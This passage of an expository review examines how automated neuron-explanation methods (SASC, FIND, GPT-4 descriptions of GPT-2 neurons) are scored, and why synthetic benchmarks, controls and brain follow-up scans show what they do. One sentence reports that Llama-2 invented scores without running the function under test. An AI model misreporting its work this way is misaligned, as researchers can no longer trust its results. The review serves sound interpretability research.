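Among the 31 factors with human labels, SASC's explanations scored much lower in deeper layers. They scored at least 1σ_f for six of nine factors in layers 0 to 4, but for only four of 18 in layer 10, where the median score was about 0.3σ_f. Deeper layers combine more context, so their factors may have no short description or may have one that three-word phrases can't reveal, and the scores don't distinguish these cases.

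SASC's lead over the human labels is also weaker than the averages suggest (1.6 for SASC and 1.0 for the human labels). SASC won 19 of the 31 comparisons, and 31 flips of a fair coin would give at least 19 heads about 14% of the time. Two factors, on which SASC scored 11.19 and 9.83, account for the whole difference in averages. Without them, SASC averages 0.99 and the human labels average 1.11.

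The explanation that scored 9.83 may be wrong. The human label for that factor describes consecutive nouns in an enumeration, while SASC's explanation was "different aspects of culture, such as art, music, literature, history, and technology". That explanation is itself an enumeration, so if GPT-3 wrote test sentences with similar lists, the factor could have responded to the lists rather than to culture.

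Wording can also change a score a great deal. For a factor in layer 2, the human label "left. Verb. leaving, exiting" scored 5.30, while SASC's explanation, "leaving or being left", scored 0.91, even though the two mean nearly the same thing. Perhaps the human label led GPT-3 to use the word "left" more often.

#### Relevance to a task

Singh and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on the explanation score. They trained a simple classifier to sort texts using the strengths of BERT's factors, then checked whether the explanations of the 25 most influential factors were relevant to the task. For news topics, 96% were relevant, with explanations such as "professional sports teams" and "financial investments". For film reviews 44% were relevant, and for emotions in tweets 35%.

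The news result is encouraging because the classifier chose the factors without using their explanations. But the check has no baseline of randomly chosen factors, and a person decided what counted as relevant. Several of the news factors are also the same pattern at different layers. SASC gave factor 378 an explanation about sports teams at every layer from 0 to 8. This is some evidence that SASC is consistent, but it means the 25 explanations aren't 25 separate successes. At layer 10, SASC described the same factor as "locations".

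#### Why these are not recovery rates

An explanation score measures the strength of a response, not whether the explanation is correct, so we can't infer from a mean score of 1.77σ_f what share of the explanations are correct.

One might try to convert scores into recovery rates using the synthetic modules, on which higher scores went with higher accuracy. The trouble is that the conversion depends on how many explanations were correct to begin with. If a share *c* of all explanations is correct, and a share *h* of the correct ones and *w* of the wrong ones score above some cutoff, then the share of high-scoring explanations that are correct is

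ch / (ch + (1 − c)w)

Suppose 90% of correct explanations score high (*h* = 0.9), and so do 30% of wrong ones (*w* = 0.3). If 88% of all explanations are correct, as on the synthetic modules, about 96% of the high-scoring ones are correct. If only 40% are correct, that share falls to 67%, even though *h* and *w* are the same. In practice *h* and *w* would probably change too, since wrong explanations of a neuron with several meanings may often describe one of them and score well.

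#### The brain modules

SASC's explanations of 1,500 brain-response modules had a mean score of 1.27σ_f. Singh and colleagues chose voxels whose responses the fitted models predicted well, not voxels that seemed easy to explain. But the score measures only how well an explanation fits the model of a voxel, so they also compared the explanations with recorded brain responses.

For this comparison, they built scorers in almost the same way as the 54 synthetic modules. Each explanation served as the keyphrase of a new scorer, which used Instructor embeddings to measure how close the explanation was to the words the person had heard between eight and two seconds earlier. The rank correlation between this scorer's output and the voxel's response averaged 0.033, with a standard error of 0.002.

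That correlation is clearly above zero but very small. The fitted models had a mean correlation of 0.35 with the responses of the same voxels, so reducing a model to a short phrase lost most of its predictive power. The test was hard, though, because it used only three stories, and a story may hardly mention food preparation or laughter. Singh and colleagues note that published correlations for predicting voxels from language are often between 0.01 and 0.1.

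### Necessary but not sufficient

Schwettmann and colleagues say the capabilities FIND tests are "necessary, but not sufficient" for automated interpretability. In their view, the ultimate test is whether a method produces useful insights about real models, which FIND doesn't measure.

Success on synthetic scorers is plausibly necessary for success on real neurons, because a method that can't name the topic of a function built around one topic is unlikely to do better on a messier neuron. But this holds only if the method gets the same kind of material in both cases. Researchers studying a real neuron can usually collect strongly activating texts first, so GPT-4's low score on FIND without examples may be weak evidence of how well it would do on real neurons.

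Some good methods can't be tested this way. FIND gives a method only inputs and outputs, but MAPS, a framework that Feldhus and Kopf describe, infers what an attention head does from its weights. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that most interpretability research examines the model's internals.

A failure is more damaging when it isn't caused by the form of the test. Llama-2 invented scores without running the function, and a model that does this can't be trusted with real neurons either. Nor can a method that misses an obvious topic despite having on-topic examples from a sound scorer.

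As for sufficiency, suppose that a share *k* of real neurons resemble the synthetic modules and that a method recovers a share *r* of those. Its success rate over all neurons must then lie between

rk and rk + (1 − k)

If *r* = 0.88 and *k* = 0.9, the range is 79% to 89%, which would be quite informative. If *k* = 0.3 and *r* is the same, the range is 26% to 96%. The top of the range assumes the method always succeeds on the harder neurons, so the true value is probably nearer the bottom. Synthetic tests can estimate *r* but provide no information about *k*.

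In 2023, automated methods did not yet meet even the necessary condition of describing synthetic functions reliably. Schwettmann and colleagues report that their best agent failed to describe 48% of FIND's functions adequately. This figure includes numeric and string functions, so it isn't the failure rate for concept scorers alone.

### Tests on real neurons in 2023

Huang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons in two ways. In the first, an observational test of precision and recall, OpenAI's high-scoring descriptions had an average F1 of 0.56.

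They then checked whether several neurons with similar descriptions do better together. For each description, they trained a linear classifier to predict from those neurons' activations whether a text fits the description. The table compares its F1 with that of a classifier trained on randomly chosen neurons.

| Number of neurons | Neurons with the closest descriptions | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
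| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

A single neuron chosen by its description is much better than a random one, so the descriptions carry information. The advantage almost disappears with 16 neurons. This fits the idea that networks spread concepts over many neurons. If they do, describing neurons individually may miss much of what matters.

#### Changing a neuron's value

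The intervention test asked whether the network uses a neuron for the concept in its description. Suppose the description is "years". The test then works as follows:

1. Give the model "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
2. Give it "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. See whether the model now answers 2001 instead of 2024.

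If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001. Huang and colleagues tested four concepts this way (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations), with tasks such as converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming a capital. Descriptions involving these concepts covered about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the total.

Researchers replaced the activations of groups of neurons, ranging from 1% of a layer to the whole layer. On most tasks, replacing neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions changed the answer about as often as replacing neurons chosen at random. Replacing neurons described as responding to numbers changed the answer more often than replacing random ones, but far less often than replacing neurons chosen more directly, by looking for activations that were high on the relevant words and low on others.

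The direct method's success shows that the tasks could detect an effect. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons it ranked highest accounted for 80% of the causal effect. That 20% is still hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

The descriptions could still be true despite these results, because a neuron can respond to years while the model works out the next year from other neurons. GPT-4 described what activates each neuron, and the intervention test examined a stronger claim about what the neuron does. But anyone who wants to edit a model needs the stronger claim to be true, and choosing neurons by these descriptions would mostly have been no better than choosing at random.

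Even recovering all 54 keyphrases would not show that a method can find the neurons a model relies on, because nothing uses a synthetic scorer's output. Changing the output of the "sports" module, for example, would not change any later behavior.

### Known answers inside a network

Researchers can test the stronger claim by putting a known answer inside a network. They can train a model on data with a planted pattern, such as a code word that always precedes a certain reply, or translate a short program directly into a network's weights. In both cases, they can change a component's value and see whether the output changes as it should.

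Training the model guarantees only its behavior. The model may spread the keyphrase over many neurons, so the builder has to find those neurons before knowing the correct explanation for any of them. Translating a program into weights puts each step in a known place, but those weights may be much tidier than a trained model's, and a method that works on them may fail when concepts overlap.

Researchers can also test these methods on circuits they have already traced in real models. A circuit is a group of components that work together on a task. Feldhus and Kopf describe one in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some of its attention heads detect the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the end. The MIB benchmark suite now includes this circuit as a standard task for circuit-finding methods. The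 circuit is a real mechanism in a trained model, but its answer key comes from human analysis and could be incomplete. Feldhus and Kopf still consider automatic description of arbitrary circuits an open problem.

#### Untrained networks and random scorers

Synthetic scorers with known keyphrases test whether a method can find the right answer. Researchers can also test whether a metric gives good scores when it shouldn't, for example by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones and running the same explanation method again. If the scores hardly fall, they aren't evidence that training produced the concepts in the explanations.

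SASC could well produce high scores on an untrained network. Even with random weights, a language model gives each word its own vector, so a given unit responds more to some words than to others. If a unit happened to respond strongly to "left", SASC could collect phrases with that word, describe them as being about leaving and get a positive explanation score. The explanation might be accurate, but it would not show that the network had learned a concept of leaving.

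A scorer that assigns every text a fixed random number is a stricter control, because its scores have no pattern to explain. SASC's explanations of it would still score about 0.5σ_f on average, because SASC keeps the best of five candidates. Many of the scores for BERT's layer 10 are no higher than that. Adding a few dozen random scorers to a synthetic test set would take almost no extra effort, and it would show how high a score must be to be distinguishable from chance.

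Metrics that use a second language model need a further control. Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's skill at finding patterns rather than the quality of the description. Chen recommends shuffling the descriptions, which can check for this. When Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons in their observational test, without a classifier, the average F1 fell to 0.00. Their measure therefore passes this control, but that doesn't show it can distinguish a good description from a slightly better one.

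#### Whether rankings carry over

Synthetic tests with inflated recovery rates would still be useful if the method that did better on synthetic modules also did better on real neurons. The SASC and FIND results don't show whether this is true. Singh and colleagues compared SASC with the summarizing baseline on the 54 synthetic modules, but on BERT they compared it only with human labels. Schwettmann and colleagues ran their agents only on FIND's functions.

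A direct test would run several methods on both synthetic scorers and real neurons, and grade the explanations of the real neurons on fresh texts, using a measure such as F1. It would need enough methods to make a chance match between the two rankings unlikely. Three methods would rank in the same order on both by chance one time in six, and five methods one time in 120. The test should also report results by type of module, since a method could be best at naming topics and worst at describing grammar.

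### Follow-up experiments on the brain

The brain modules can provide evidence that synthetic scorers can't, because researchers can return to the volunteers and test an explanation with new text. In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories in language*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) did this with a method closely related to SASC. They had a language model write stories in which each paragraph focused on the explanation for a different voxel, and three people read the stories in a scanner.

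The researchers tested 17 voxels in each of three people. Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraph than to the other paragraphs, compared with the roughly half expected if the explanations were worthless. The average increase was statistically significant for each person. Overall it was 0.198 standard deviations, while the estimated maximum for most voxels was 0.4 to 0.7. The explanations therefore captured some of what the voxels respond to, but produced only part of the possible effect.

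A paragraph that drives a voxel doesn't establish how broad the voxel's explanation should be. One explanation was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues doubt that any part of the brain is specifically selective for birthdays. They think the voxel more likely responds to something like social gatherings. A paragraph about a birthday party should drive the voxel in either case, so the experiment needs a second paragraph about a gathering that isn't a birthday.

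They used contrasts of this kind on three brain regions that all respond to places. Stories written for one region also drove the other two, so the team looked for explanations that would drive one region and suppress the others. This worked for two regions, with "location names" for one and "unappetizing foods" for the other. The explanation for the third, "spatial positioning & directions", still drove all three. *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments*, a Microsoft Research post about the study, overstates the result by saying the method separated all three.

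Success also varied between people. In a search for small specialized areas in the front of the brain, 47 of 73 candidate areas responded significantly to the stories written for them in one person, but only 21 of 128 did in another. The team had already discarded candidates with unstable explanations, so the success rate can be low even after filtering.

A later study by the same group, *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (2025), starts from the explanations. The researchers turn theories into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the input mention time?", and have a language model answer them for each piece of text. They then fit a simple model that predicts brain responses from the answers. Each input to this model resembles a FIND concept scorer in that the researchers chose its meaning in advance. According to the summary on Ecosyste.ms, a version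 with only 35 questions predicted brain responses better than existing baselines, and a follow-up scan agreed well with the resulting maps of the brain. The method avoids guessing what a fitted model responds to, but it can only find concepts that somebody thought to ask about.

Antonello and colleagues also investigated why some of the original 51 voxels failed to respond. The paragraphs matched their explanations well, and the closeness of the match had almost no correlation with success. The fitted models also mostly predicted higher responses to the paragraphs. The researchers concluded that the failures came largely from these models, which can predict a voxel's responses to the recorded stories well without capturing what drives them. Explanations were more reliable when two models of the same voxel, built from different language models, ranked phrases similarly. A synthetic module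 can't fail this way, because its function is the thing being explained rather than a model of something else.
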